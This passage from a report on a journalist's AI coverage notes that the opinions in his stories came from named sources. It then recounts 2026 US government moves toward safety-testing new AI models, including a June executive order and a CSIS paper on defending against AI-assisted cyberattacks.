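In both AI stories, Sakellariadis reported on how officials and companies handled AI, and the opinions came from other people. The unnamed DHS official and Branch condemned the ChatGPT uploads, and Cilluffo approved of the White House meetings. Sakellariadis openly made recommendations to Congress in his ransomware study, but no comparable statement of his own views on AI has turned up.

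By early May the administration was considering an executive order that could make several agencies responsible for safety-testing new models, as The New York Times first reported. Officials were also discussing a separate framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI before federal, state and local governments used it, according to Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). One of Axios's two sources said that work on the framework began before Mythos was released, so the model and the industry meetings cannot have prompted all of this activity.

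The White House issued an executive order in June. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the government should set priorities and share security guidelines for defending against AI-assisted attacks, and described the order as a start on that work. It is unclear how much the companies' meetings with the White House shaped the order.
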